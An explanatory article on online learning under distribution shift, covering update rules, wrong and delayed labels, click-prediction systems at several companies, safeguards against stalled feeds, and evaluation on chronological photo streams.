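# Online learning under distribution shift and memory constraints: why streaming training is used and what it risks

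## How a model learns from a stream, and how wrong labels enter it

Online learning, also called stream learning, streaming training or incremental learning, updates a machine-learning model as new data arrive, one example or one small batch at a time. In the more familiar offline training, a developer first collects and stores a fixed dataset, and the training program can pass over it many times before anyone uses the model. Typical uses of online learning include fraud detection, recommendation and sensor monitoring. It suits problems where there is too much data to keep or where older data no longer describe current conditions. However, a wrong label affects the model soon after it arrives, often before anyone has looked at it, and if the system has discarded the data, there is nothing left to retrain on.

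An example pairs an input, such as the text of an email or a set of sensor readings, with a label, which is the answer the model should give (spam, overheating). The model is a function that turns an input into a prediction using adjustable numbers called parameters. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes offline algorithms, which need the whole training set before they can produce a model, from online algorithms, which produce a working model without it and keep updating that model while it is in use. The survey reserves "streaming" for a stricter case, in which each example is processed only once or a few times and both memory and processing time are limited. The terms are often used more loosely. Sebastian Buschjäger's *Learning From Data Streams* (Lamarr Institute, 2026), for example, treats stream learning and online learning as essentially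 the same.

### The update rule

Online learners that use gradients follow one line of arithmetic:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient on the current batch

The gradient comes from a loss, a number that is large when the predictions on the batch are far from the labels. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly, so subtracting it moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Offline training of a neural network normally uses the same update rule. The two methods differ in where the batch comes from (a shuffled store offline, newly arrived data online) and what happens to it afterwards. Hu, Schölkopf and Sanyal observe in *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) that each update in online gradient descent depends only on the previous model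 and the current data. Whatever remains of earlier data is therefore mixed together in the parameters.

The smallest possible case has one parameter and no input. Suppose a program keeps an estimate of the price of some grocery item, and each new till receipt supplies a label. The textbook section *A.1 Rolling Average* uses grocery prices for the same purpose, because they go up and down in the short term and creep upwards over a longer one. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is simply the estimate minus the label, and the rule becomes

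new estimate = estimate + r(label − estimate)

where r is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If the estimate is £4.00, the receipt shows £4.50 and r is 0.1, the new estimate is £4.05. Forecasters call this exponential smoothing; Jensen (2004), in *Forecasting Theory*, describes it as the old estimate plus a proportion of the observed error. The example is useful because every consequence of a wrong label can be worked out by hand. It shows a trade-off and does not measure any real system: a real model has many parameters, and its percentages would be different.

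### Predicting before learning

A stream has no natural point at which training stops and testing starts, so practitioners test on each example before they train on it. The current model makes a prediction for each new input, the program records the error when the true label arrives, and the example then updates the model. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) describes this procedure, known as test-then-train or prequential evaluation, as the most common in practice. The score includes the model's poor early predictions, so it is more pessimistic than a score on held-out data. Using a sliding window of recent errors, or giving older errors less weight, reduces this effect. The score also needs a baseline, and Buschjäger points out that repeating the last observed value is a surprisingly strong one in many tasks. In the price example,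 this baseline is the case r = 1.

Labels can take a long time to arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, mention card fraud, which a chargeback confirms only after weeks. They also mention credit decisions, where labels exist only for the applicants the lender accepted, so the model's own decisions hide some of its mistakes. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes a standard way to handle delayed labels, in which the system holds examples in a buffer until their labels arrive, then uses them for testing, training or both.

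Test-then-train uses the same label to score the model and then to train it, so a wrong label corrupts both the score and the parameters.

### Too much to store, or too much change

People train this way because of two different problems. The first is limited storage. Buschjäger gives the example of a temperature sensor inside a car engine that takes hundreds of readings a second, on a small device that has to react at once. Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues (2025), in *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams*, put the memory of such very small devices at about 100 KB to 1 MB. At four bytes a reading and 250 readings a second, 100 KB fills up in 100 seconds, with no room left for the model. Even if the engine behaved the same way for years, a model on the device would still have to learn from readings it cannot keep.

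The second problem is that what a model has learned goes out of date. Buschjäger estimates that a large language model's knowledge of the world is outdated after about six months. The old training data may still be available, but retraining from scratch takes enormous computing resources, and continuing from the current parameters takes less. A news recommender has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its readers' interests change.

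The reason for streaming affects whether wrong labels can be repaired later. An operator who streams because the world changes may well be able to keep a log of recent batches, which makes repair possible, while the engine sensor can't keep one. But the choice is rarely between storing everything and storing nothing. Lourenço and colleagues consider a single pass with no stored data too strict a requirement for many devices, and think a replay buffer (a small store of past examples that the program mixes into later updates) can be well worth its memory. They see the core constraint as the lack of control over when data and labels arrive, and in what order.

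### What can change in the data

Distribution shift is any change over time in the data a model receives. Three quantities help distinguish the kinds of shift: p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each label occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given input. A survey by Gama and colleagues uses the example of a reader who is looking for a flat and wants a program to pick out relevant property articles. If the news site appoints a new editor and the writing style changes, the inputs look different but the same articles remain relevant. This is input shift, or covariate shift. If a crisis brings more articles on dwellings and fewer on holiday homes, the proportion of relevant articles changes, but articles of each sort read as they did before. This is label shift, or prior probability shift. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the articles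 that were relevant before no longer are, so p(y|x) has changed. This is concept drift, which the survey calls "real" concept drift because some writers use "concept drift" for any shift.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between input shift and label shift subtle. Its example of label shift is a model trained on a medical study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people, then used on the general population. Label shift can also make a model seem to be failing when its rule is as good as ever. If a classifier is right on 95% of class A and 70% of class B, and class B grows from 10% of the stream to 40%, overall accuracy falls from 92.5% to 85% even though accuracy on each class is unchanged. Prati and de Faria warn that such changes can set off false alarms in programs that detect drift.

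Shifts also differ in speed. In the survey's examples, readings jump when a factory replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, and change gradually as a sensor wears out. A reader may alternate between two interests before settling on one, and old fashions return. A single odd reading is an outlier and requires no adaptation.

Concept drift is a difficult kind of shift to detect because it may not change the inputs, only the labels that go with them. A burst of wrong labels looks the same, since familiar inputs suddenly come with unfamiliar labels. Gama and colleagues require an adaptive model to detect drift as soon as possible and also to be robust to noise, but these requirements conflict. If the program waits for confirmation, it adapts late to real changes, but if it doesn't wait, it also adapts to wrong labels.

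### Small memory without forgetting, and forgetting with a large one

How much past data a program stores is separate from how quickly old data lose their influence. For example, if r shrinks as labels accumulate, so that r = 1/n for the nth label, the price estimate equals the plain mean of every label so far. The program stores only that estimate and a counter, but the first label counts as much as the latest.

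If r is held constant instead, each new label enters with weight r and multiplies the weight of everything before it by 1 − r. A label k steps old therefore has weight r(1−r)^k. At r = 0.1, the newest label supplies 10% of the estimate, a label ten steps old 3.5%, and a label fifty steps old about 0.05%. The learner deliberately forgets old labels this way, using the same small amount of memory and storing no examples.

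The opposite combination exists as well. A program can keep every example on disk and give the old ones less weight when it trains, which the survey calls gradual forgetting. A sliding window stores and forgets: the last W examples count in full and older ones not at all, and the program has to hold all W in order to know what to drop. Reservoir sampling stores a little and prefers nothing recent. It keeps k examples, admits the ith arrival with probability k/i, and discards one of the stored examples at random to make room, so that the store remains a fair sample of the whole stream. (Neural networks can also lose old knowledge without anyone intending it, through the overwriting that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.)

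The model forgets on purpose because an estimate that averages over a long past lags behind the present. Suppose the price rises by a steady amount v per receipt. Once the estimate is rising at the same pace, each update adds v. Since each update also equals r times the gap between label and estimate, the gap is v/r. If v is one penny, the estimate trails the next receipt by 10p at r = 0.1 and by £1 at r = 0.01. If the receipts come h steps late, the gap grows by a further hv. The plain mean of the latest 10,000 receipts would be about £50 behind, with the price having climbed £100 over those receipts.

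A small r has the advantage of averaging out random error. If the labels scatter independently around a fixed true price, the estimate's scatter is √(r/(2−r)) times that of the labels, or 23% at r = 0.1 and 7% at r = 0.01. Jensen concludes that practical forecasting requires an intermediate value. The right value depends on how fast prices move and how inaccurate the labels are, and an operator may not know either.

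### How labels go wrong

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, attributes wrong labels to human error, ambiguous cases, faulty annotation pipelines, broken sensors and sometimes deliberate corruption. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 5% for the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets, and adds that even well-known image benchmarks contain some. Such figures come from datasets that someone could go back and check, whereas the share of wrong labels in a stream that nobody stored is usually unknown.

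Random corruption is the mildest kind. In the standard model for two classes, each label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half, regardless of the example. A rule whose true error rate is e then disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1−2η)e. With 5% of labels flipped, rules with true error rates of 10% and 20% appear to have rates of 14% and 23%. The noise raises both rates but preserves their order, so with enough data a training program can still find the better rule. This is why Diochnos reports positive results for random noise at any rate below one half.

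Systematic corruption depends on the example or on the apparatus that produced the label. Some cases are hard for every annotator, and a faulty till gets the same product wrong each time. According to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), random slips in crowdsourced labels are probably easy to fix, while errors on examples that people find difficult seem harder. If every label in the price example is too high by D, the estimate settles at D above the truth for any constant r, and so does the mean of a stored dataset. More data of the same kind will not remove the error, so somebody has to compare the labels with an outside source.

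Deliberate corruption is called poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) defines it as altering a small fraction of the training data to make the trained classifier satisfy an attacker's objectives. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by how the examples are selected. Under noise, chance determines which examples can be tampered with, while a poisoner can choose them, up to a limit.

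An adversary who can corrupt only randomly selected examples can still do far more harm than random label flips. Diochnos proves a theorem by Kearns and Li about an adversary who may replace both the input and the label in a random fraction of the examples. No learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once that fraction reaches ε/(1+ε), which is about 4.8% for a 5% target. The proof requires only one rare input on which two candidate rules disagree. The adversary supplies that input with the wrong label exactly as often as it occurs naturally with the right one, so the data look the same whichever rule is true.

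That theorem holds for data the learner can examine without a time limit. In a stream, the attacker can also choose when to act. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) analyses attacks in which the attacker changes labels as they arrive to drive the model towards a chosen target. As recently as 2018, Wang and Chaudhuri wrote that most work on poisoning concerned the offline setting and that attacks on online learning were not well understood.

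### Ten wrong labels in a row

The timing of wrong labels also matters in the price example, even without an attacker. Suppose the till records a double pack as a single one, so that B receipts in a row are too high by D. The earlier, correct labels then have a total weight of (1−r)^B and the wrong ones have the rest, so the errors raise the estimate by (1−(1−r)^B)D. Each correct receipt after that multiplies this displacement by 1 − r. The table uses B = 10 and includes the lag described earlier.

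| Estimate | Lag when v = 0.01 | Displacement after ten wrong labels | Correct labels until half of it has gone | Correct labels until it is below 1% of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant r = 0.1 | 0.1 | 65% of D | 7 | 40 |
| Constant r = 0.01 | 1 | 9.6% of D | 69 | 225 |
| Mean of the latest 10,000 labels, all stored | about 50 | 0.1% of D | no gradual fading; it goes when the labels leave the store | below 1% throughout |

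The largest displacement is much smaller at r = 0.01 than at r = 0.1, but the displacement lasts longer. Summed over every estimate from the first wrong label onwards, it comes to D per wrong label, or 10D in all, at both rates. Which rate is worse depends on the use. A large, brief displacement might be a problem for a cooling system that acts on a threshold, while a small, lasting one might be a problem for a shop that reprices its stock every day.

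Jensen treats a window of twenty observations as roughly comparable to r = 0.1, though the two respond somewhat differently to wrong labels. Ten wrong labels move the window's mean by 50% of D, and twenty correct labels then remove that error completely, whereas at r = 0.1 about 8% of D remains after the same twenty correct labels. The window requires storing twenty labels.

The test-then-train score is misleading throughout. At r = 0.1 and with otherwise constant prices, the first wrong receipt produces an error of D and the tenth an error of only 0.39D, so the estimate appears to be improving while it is getting worse. The first correct receipt after those ten produces an error of 0.65D, so the start of the recovery looks like a fault.

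### What a stored dataset makes possible

Offline training could have done better with the same ten labels, largely because it can shuffle the data. If the ten wrong receipts had arrived 100 steps apart, with correct ones between them, the displacement would never have exceeded about 10% of D at r = 0.1, and would have peaked at about 1.6% at r = 0.01. Shuffling a stored dataset breaks up runs of errors in this way, but a program that learns in a single pass has to take examples in the order they arrive, which an attacker may control.

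A stored dataset can also be inspected for wrong labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) lists three ways of dealing with noisy data: use an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels, find the wrong labels and remove them before training, or find them and send them to an expert for review, though it cautions that experts also make labelling mistakes. The second and third require the examples to be available for checking. In a single pass, a label can be checked only between its arrival and the update that uses it, and lengthening that interval reduces accuracy when the data are changing. Holding each receipt back for ten steps while someone checks it would double the lag at r = 0.1, from 10p to 20p. The checker would still have to decide without the evidence that arrives later, which often exposes a bad label.

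If wrong labels are found in a stored dataset, the developer can delete them and retrain. Hu and colleagues call retraining from scratch without the offending data the gold standard for removing its influence. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as effective but often infeasible because of the computation it requires, so keeping the data may be less of an advantage for a very large model than it seems. Still, a model trained in a single pass without a log can't be retrained this way at all. In the price estimate, someone who knew the size and date of each error could correct the result exactly by subtracting rD(1−r)^k for each one. No such simple subtraction is available for a neural network, because later gradients depend on parameters that the wrong labels had already altered. Under suitable convexity conditions, old influence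 does shrink by a constant factor per step, but neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

An operator without the data may still have a copy of the model saved before the wrong labels arrived. Restoring it removes the wrong labels' entire effect, but also everything else the model has learned since. If the copy is 200 receipts old and the price has risen by a penny with each receipt, the restored estimate starts £2 further behind the current price.

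Tolerant algorithms are the only remedy on the 2019 list that works unchanged in a single pass, but they slow the program's response to real changes. Suppose the program treats any error above 50p as 50p. At r = 0.1, no receipt can then move the estimate by more than 5p, and ten wrong ones can move it by at most 50p, however large D is. But if the true price jumps by £5, the program needs 90 receipts to come within 50p of the new price, compared with 22 without the cap.

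## Advertising and recommendation models trained on clicks

When a web page has space for an advertisement, an advertising system estimates the probability that the user will click on each candidate ad. This probability, the click-through rate (CTR), helps determine which ads win the auction for the space, in what order they appear and what the advertisers pay. Systems that recommend videos or shop items rank their candidates in a similar way. The training labels come from users' behaviour, with a click counted as positive and the absence of a click as negative. There are far too many labels to check by hand.

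Search logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao for 1 September 2026 contain 453 million exposures of 1.40 million items to 30.2 million users, according to *Progressive Learning from Content to Relevance to Personalization for CTR Prediction* (2026). That is more than 5,000 new examples a second. Unlike the engine sensor, a company of this size can store such a log, but its data change too quickly for occasional retraining. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) attributes large shifts in Twitter's click rates to new campaigns and special events. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), which describes a recommendation system at TikTok's owner ByteDance, adds that a user's interests can change from one minute to the next. New users and items are also difficult because many of these models hold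 a separate list of parameters, called an embedding, for each user and item. The embedding of an ad that started this morning contains little useful information until labels for that ad arrive.

### From an impression to an update

Each training example starts with an impression, the display of one ad or item to one user. The system records the inputs to its prediction under a unique key. If the user clicks, a separate log records the click under the same key, and a program called a joiner matches the two records. A non-click creates no record, so the joiner holds each impression for a fixed time, called the waiting window. It labels the impression positive if a click arrives in that time, and negative if the window closes without one. The training program then updates the model on the labelled example, and another program copies the changed parameters to the machines that answer users' requests.

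A longer window needs more memory because the joiner has to keep the inputs of every impression still waiting for a label. A user may take days to buy something, so ByteDance's joiner holds recent impressions in memory and older ones on disk. It sends each finished example to both the online training program and an archive. The company can retrain from the archive when it changes the model's design, and could also do so to remove the effect of wrong labels.

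### Google's single pass over billions of examples

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described how Google predicted clicks on the ads beside its search results. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up one coefficient for each of an example's features, such as a word in the query or the user's country, and converts the sum into a probability. There were billions of possible features, but a typical example contained only hundreds, so each update changed few coefficients. The training program needed to read each example only once.

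In this model, the gradient for a feature that is present is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a click and 0 for a non-click. At p = 2%, a click moves a coefficient 49 times as far as a non-click (0.98 against 0.02). Losing a few clicks therefore does damage far out of proportion to their share of the labels.

Ordinary gradient descent leaves nearly every coefficient slightly different from zero, and Google had to copy the model to many data centres. Its update method, FTRL-Proximal, stores a running total z of the gradients for each feature, adjusted for changes in the learning rate. It calculates the coefficient w from that total only when an example needs it:

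w = 0 if |z| ≤ λ; otherwise w = −η(z − λ × the sign of z)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is a threshold. A feature with little evidence in either direction gets a coefficient of exactly zero and takes up no space in the copies. With λ = 0, the method produces the same coefficients as gradient descent. Google compared the method with a simpler rule that ignores a feature until it has occurred a set number of times. At equal accuracy, the simpler rule left more than three times as many non-zero coefficients.

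Google also saved memory during training. In some models, half of all distinct features occurred only once in billions of examples, so Google used a Bloom filter, a compact approximate counter, to keep features out of the model until they had occurred more than twice. This saved 66% of the memory and increased the error, measured as 1 − AUC, by only 0.008%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clicked impression scores higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Storing each coefficient in 16 bits instead of 64 saved 75% of the memory for coefficients, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

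Giving each feature its own learning rate reduced the error by 11.2%, in a setting where Google considered a 1% reduction large. Each rate is α/(β + √S), where S is the sum of that feature's past squared gradients and α and β are constants. The coefficient for a new ad therefore changes faster than the coefficient for a common word, so a few wrong labels can change the prediction for a new ad substantially. Wrong labels barely change a long-established coefficient, but any error that does build up there fades slowly because the learning rate never rises again.

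### What fresher training gains

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He et al., 2014) measured how quickly a click model goes out of date. A model trained on one day of data became less accurate over the following six days. Retraining daily instead of weekly reduced normalised entropy by about 1%. Normalised entropy is the model's log loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what actually happened, divided by the log loss of always predicting the average click-through rate. Combining decision trees with logistic regression gave a larger gain, improving on either method alone by over 3%.

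The ByteDance experiment tested much shorter intervals. Liu and colleagues used seven days of public ad data from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and divided the last two into consecutive pieces. They tested the model on each piece, trained it on the same piece, and then updated the copy that made the predictions before moving to the next. Another model received no updates after the fifth day.

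| Interval between updates | AUC with online training (%) | AUC without updates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 |

Most of the gain came from updating the model at all, and halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. The simulation also made every label available as soon as its piece ended, so it did not include the effect of late clicks. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. That is far more than in the simulation, but the two results are hard to compare because Liu and colleagues do not give the age of the model that the online one replaced.

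Copying the parameters has since become a bottleneck. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Copying 10% of a 200-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes. Their system, LiveUpdate, trains small corrections on the serving machines, where processor use peaked at about 20%. It was 0.04 to 0.24% more accurate than methods that copy only changed parameters. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) concludes that retraining the model regularly matters much more than frequently refreshing stored user embeddings.

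### How a late click becomes a wrong label

Suppose a system shows an ad 10,000 times and 200 users eventually click, so the true CTR is 2%. Of these users, 120 click within ten minutes, 78 more within a day, and 2 after that. With a ten-minute window, the joiner labels 80 clicked impressions as non-clicks. These false negatives make up only 0.8% of all labels, but they reduce the apparent CTR from 2% to 1.2%.

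A one-day window misses only two clicks and gives a CTR of 1.98%, but every label is a day old when the model receives it. If a promotion raises the true CTR to 3% at noon, the labels from the ten-minute window start to reflect the change at 12:10, but their CTR is 1.8%, which is 40% too low. The labels from the one-day window predate the promotion until noon the next day, when their CTR rises to 2.97%.

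Dividing every estimate by 0.6 would correct them only if the same share of clicks were late for every ad, and that share is likely to vary. Suppose users click on ad A at a true rate of 2%, and 90% of those clicks arrive within the window. Ad B has a true rate of 3%, but it is a video that many users watch before clicking, so only 40% of its clicks arrive in time. The labels then show 1.8% for A and 1.2% for B, and the model ranks the ad with the lower true rate first. More data would not help because the error is systematic.

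### Corrections tested at Twitter

Twitter dispensed with the window. Its training program treated each new impression as a non-click immediately and, if the user clicked later, added a second copy with a positive label. Ktena and colleagues chose this arrangement because, in Twitter's internal tests, a delay of even five minutes in updating the model could be very damaging. Every clicked impression then appears twice, first with a wrong label and later with the right one. If the true CTR is p, the share of positive labels in the stream is

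b = p/(1 + p)

The example above gives 200 clicks among 10,200 labels, or 1.96%. The distortion is small when clicks are rare and grows with the click rate, so a true rate of 50% appears as 33%. The formula also assumes that the clicks have had time to arrive. In the first minutes of a new campaign, the model may have received only negatives.

The researchers compared ordinary log loss with four alternatives. False-negative calibration trains on the distorted stream and then converts each prediction b to p = b/(1 − b), which turns 1.96% back into 2%. False-negative weighting instead corrects the updates by multiplying the loss on each positive example by 1 + p and the loss on each negative one by (1 − p)(1 + p), using the model's current prediction for the unknown p. The positive-unlabelled loss treats negatives as unlabelled and, when a click arrives, adds a step that reverses the earlier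 negative update. The delayed feedback loss trains a second model to predict how long clicks take, so a recent impression without a click counts as weaker evidence against a click than an old one.

The table gives the results for a neural network on Twitter's video ads. Relative cross-entropy is the percentage by which the model's log loss is lower than the log loss from always predicting the average CTR, so higher is better. Revenue is per thousand ad requests, scaled so that training with ordinary log loss gives 100.

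| Method | Relative cross-entropy, stored data | Relative cross-entropy, live | Revenue, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 7.81 | 7.68 | 100 |
| Delayed feedback loss | 12.11 | not tested | not tested |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | 13.57 | 12.27 | 137 |
| False-negative weighting | 13.54 | 13.39 | 155.1 |
| False-negative calibration | 13.58 | 13.37 | 154.4 |

The last three methods performed about equally well on stored data, and nothing in that test indicated that the positive-unlabelled loss would diverge within two days of live training. Its live figures come from before it diverged.

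The 55% revenue gain needs some caution because the live test lasted a week, gave each method 1% of traffic and ignored advertisers' budgets, which would normally limit extra spending. The gain was also specific to Twitter's data. On public data from Criteo, with a simpler model, the best alternative scored 17.32 against 17.26 for ordinary log loss. However, that test was easier for ordinary log loss because its training data did not include the duplicate negatives.

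### Purchases and refunds

Some advertisers pay for purchases instead of clicks, and a purchase can come weeks after the click that led to it. Kwai, a video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou, counts purchases and similar actions, known as conversions, for 30 days after a click but updates its model every hour. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe how it trains on labels that are only an hour old. Their method separates two quantities:

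conversion rate within an hour = conversion rate within 30 days × share of those conversions that come within an hour

If 0.4% of clicks convert within an hour, the 30-day rate could be 0.8%, with half of the conversions arriving in the first hour, or 1%, with 40% arriving in that time. One-hour labels look the same in both cases, so the system uses a small separate model to learn the delays from conversions as they arrive. After a burst of traffic, most of these conversions come from recent clicks, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. The system corrects for this by weighting each possible delay by the number of conversions it had expected from clicks of that age.

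In a test on Kwai's stored data, a model trained on the one-hour labels without correction had an AUC of 0.9076. A hypothetical model with immediate access to the final 30-day labels reached 0.9226. TWICE reached 0.9185, recovering 73% of the difference, while a delayed feedback model from 2014 recovered 9%. In an eight-day live test, TWICE increased revenue by 1.9% over Kwai's existing system, and Kwai then adopted it for all traffic. This gain is much smaller than Twitter's, but Kwai's existing system already corrected for late labels. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990, so TWICE still underestimated conversions by about 1%.

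Refunds cause the opposite error, because a purchase counted as a success today may be refunded next week. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, used Taobao data to predict purchases that customers keep. They followed each click for three days for a purchase and six days for a refund. Predicting purchases and refunds separately overestimated kept purchases by 4%, compared with 24% for a model that predicted kept purchases directly. They also found that conversion rates varied from hour to hour, with a large drop between midnight and 4 a.m., and concluded that daily updates were too slow. The nightly drop is weak evidence for this, since a model could learn a regular daily cycle from the time of day. Changes that do not repeat are a better reason for continuous training.

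### When the click feed stalls

Late clicks produce wrong labels at a fairly steady rate, but a fault in the click log can corrupt a whole series of batches at once. Xinran He and colleagues describe what happens if the stream of clicks stalls while the stream of impressions continues. The joiner finds no clicks, so it labels every impression negative when its waiting window closes. The model trains on these labels and starts to predict click rates close to zero. This makes ads appear less valuable, so the system may win fewer auctions and show fewer ads. No attacker is involved, and each label looks normal on its own because most impressions go unclicked.

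Suppose a model with a single coefficient and a fixed learning rate of 0.01 is correctly predicting a CTR of 2% when the feed stalls. After 10,000 false non-clicks, the prediction has fallen to 0.67%, and after 100,000 it is about 0.1%. The fall slows because the gradient for a non-click equals the predicted CTR, so it shrinks as the prediction falls. Once the feed is working again, the model needs about 15,000 correctly labelled impressions to return to 1.8% after the shorter stall, or 26,000 after the longer one. Those impressions take longer to collect if the system is now showing fewer ads.

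Test-then-train evaluation would make the stall look like an improvement. A correct prediction of 2% normally has an average log loss of about 0.098. When every label is negative, the loss drops immediately to 0.020, and it keeps falling as the prediction sinks further below the true rate. Comparing two versions of the model might not reveal the problem either, because both would train on the same labels.

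As a safeguard, He et al. propose automatically disconnecting the training program from the joiner if the distribution of the training data changes abruptly. A complete loss of clicks is easy to detect, because at a CTR of 2% the chance of no clicks in 1,000 impressions is about two in a billion. A partial fault is much harder to detect. If the log loses one click in ten, it takes about 44,000 impressions before the drop is three standard deviations from the expected rate, and ordinary changes in traffic can easily be larger than that. A detector sensitive enough to catch the fault would also disconnect the training program during real changes.

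Ten years later, Meta (2024), formerly Facebook, described a similar safeguard in use. Its systems check for drift in the labels and automatically stop models from training on the affected data. A separate program tests every new snapshot, or saved copy of a model, on held-out examples before the snapshot serves any users. Meta credits this program with a 74% reduction in corrupted snapshots over two years. The test works only if the held-out labels are correct. If they came from the same stalled feed, a model that predicted no clicks would pass.

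If a bad model reaches users, engineers can return to an older snapshot, but Meta (2023) notes that this is only a stopgap and that the engineers still have to find the cause.

Advertisers can cause similar faults. Google's automated bidding relies on the conversions that advertisers report, and it receives too few if, for example, someone accidentally removes the tracking code from a website. Google's *New data exclusion controls for Smart Bidding* (2021) announced a tool that makes the bidding system ignore a chosen range of dates. The range has to include the days of the fault and any earlier days with clicks whose conversions went missing. In an example from Google's *About data exclusions*, an advertiser's uploads fail from 15 to 18 October and conversions typically take five days, so the advertiser excludes all clicks from 10 to 18 October. This discards nine days of clicks because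 of a four-day fault, including some clicks whose conversions the advertiser had reported correctly. Google advises against removing the exclusion later, even if the advertiser has corrected the data.

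## Photograph streams spanning years: what online updating gains

Most click data are private, so outsiders can rarely check how much an advertising model gains from continuous training. Researchers can run a similar check on large public collections of dated photographs by feeding them to a model as a stream in chronological order. The distribution shifts in these streams arise naturally from changes in cameras, fashions and the places people visit.

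Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021) built CLOC, one of the largest of these streams, in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts*. It contains 39 million photos from 2004 to 2014, and the model has to predict which of 712 regions of the world each photo comes from. Besides computing the usual test-then-train score, they measure retention, meaning how much the model still knows about older data, by testing it at the end of the stream on held-out photos from earlier years. The task is hard, and ordinary offline training on CLOC reaches only 10 to 20% accuracy on held-out photos, according to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024).

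### Learning rate, batch size and replay

In offline training, developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. In a changing stream, a rate that suits one year may not suit the next, so Cai and colleagues trained several copies of the model side by side at different rates. They also adjusted the amount of replay during the stream. It is uncertain whether these techniques help. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) left both out of their comparison in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* because neither improved performance.

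The 2021 experiments also compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 photos. With smaller batches, a model updates more often and makes fewer predictions from old parameters. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) used batches of 128 on CLOC for this reason.

The replay buffers in the 2021 experiments held 40,000, 4 million or all 39 million photos. According to Prabhu and colleagues' summary of the result, the problem remained hard even with unlimited storage, because limited computing power restricts how many stored photos each update can use. For example, if every update adds one randomly chosen old photo for each new one, the average photo is replayed only once over the whole stream, however large the buffer is. A photo from the middle of the stream is replayed 0.7 times on average.

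### Scoring well without looking at the picture

People often upload many photos from one trip together, so neighbouring photos in the stream tend to have the same label. Cai and colleagues reduced this effect by scoring only the first new album in each batch. Several later studies scored every photo instead, including the 2024 transformer study, which almost doubled the previous best accuracy on CLOC. Some of that gain may come from neighbouring photos sharing a label.

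Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, measured how accurately a model could predict labels from neighbouring labels alone. Their "blind classifier" uses no image data and predicts the most common label among the last few. On CLOC, using the last ten labels, it was right 17% of the time, compared with 2% for a random baseline. On CGLM, a stream of about 430,000 photos of 10,788 landmarks, it repeated the last label and was right 50% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the random baseline. Repeating the last value is also a hard baseline to beat in many other streams.

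A neural network can learn the same shortcut. Hammoud and colleagues built a deliberately flawed model, OverAdapt, which keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only its last layer on the newest photos. The table compares it with two models that train the whole network. Online accuracy is the test-then-train score.

| Photos used for training | Part trained | Online accuracy, CGLM | Online accuracy, CLOC | Retention, CGLM | Retention, CLOC |
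|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only (OverAdapt) | Last layer | 82% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Newest only | Whole network | 78% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Random sample of all stored photos | Whole network | 34% | 14% | 42% | 18% |

OverAdapt has the highest online accuracy of the three at recognising landmarks, but by the end of the stream it recognises hardly any of those it has seen. The choice of training photos explains most of the difference, since training the whole network on the newest photos gives almost the same result. Such a model would also be very vulnerable to a mislabelled album, because its batches contain no older photos to counteract the wrong labels.

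### Near-future accuracy

As a remedy, Hammoud and colleagues propose testing the model slightly further ahead. After training on photo t, the model predicts the label of photo t + 1 + S instead of photo t + 1. With S = 0, this is ordinary online accuracy. Suppose a stream consists of albums of 20 photos, each album showing a different landmark. A program that repeats the last label is right on 19 photos out of 20 when S = 0, but never right when S = 20.

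S should be large enough to remove the effect of neighbouring labels, but small enough that the data have not changed much in the meantime. The researchers therefore chose the smallest value at which the blind classifier did no better than chance. This was 256 photos for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. CLOC averages roughly 10,000 photos a day, so 16,384 photos cover about a day and a half.

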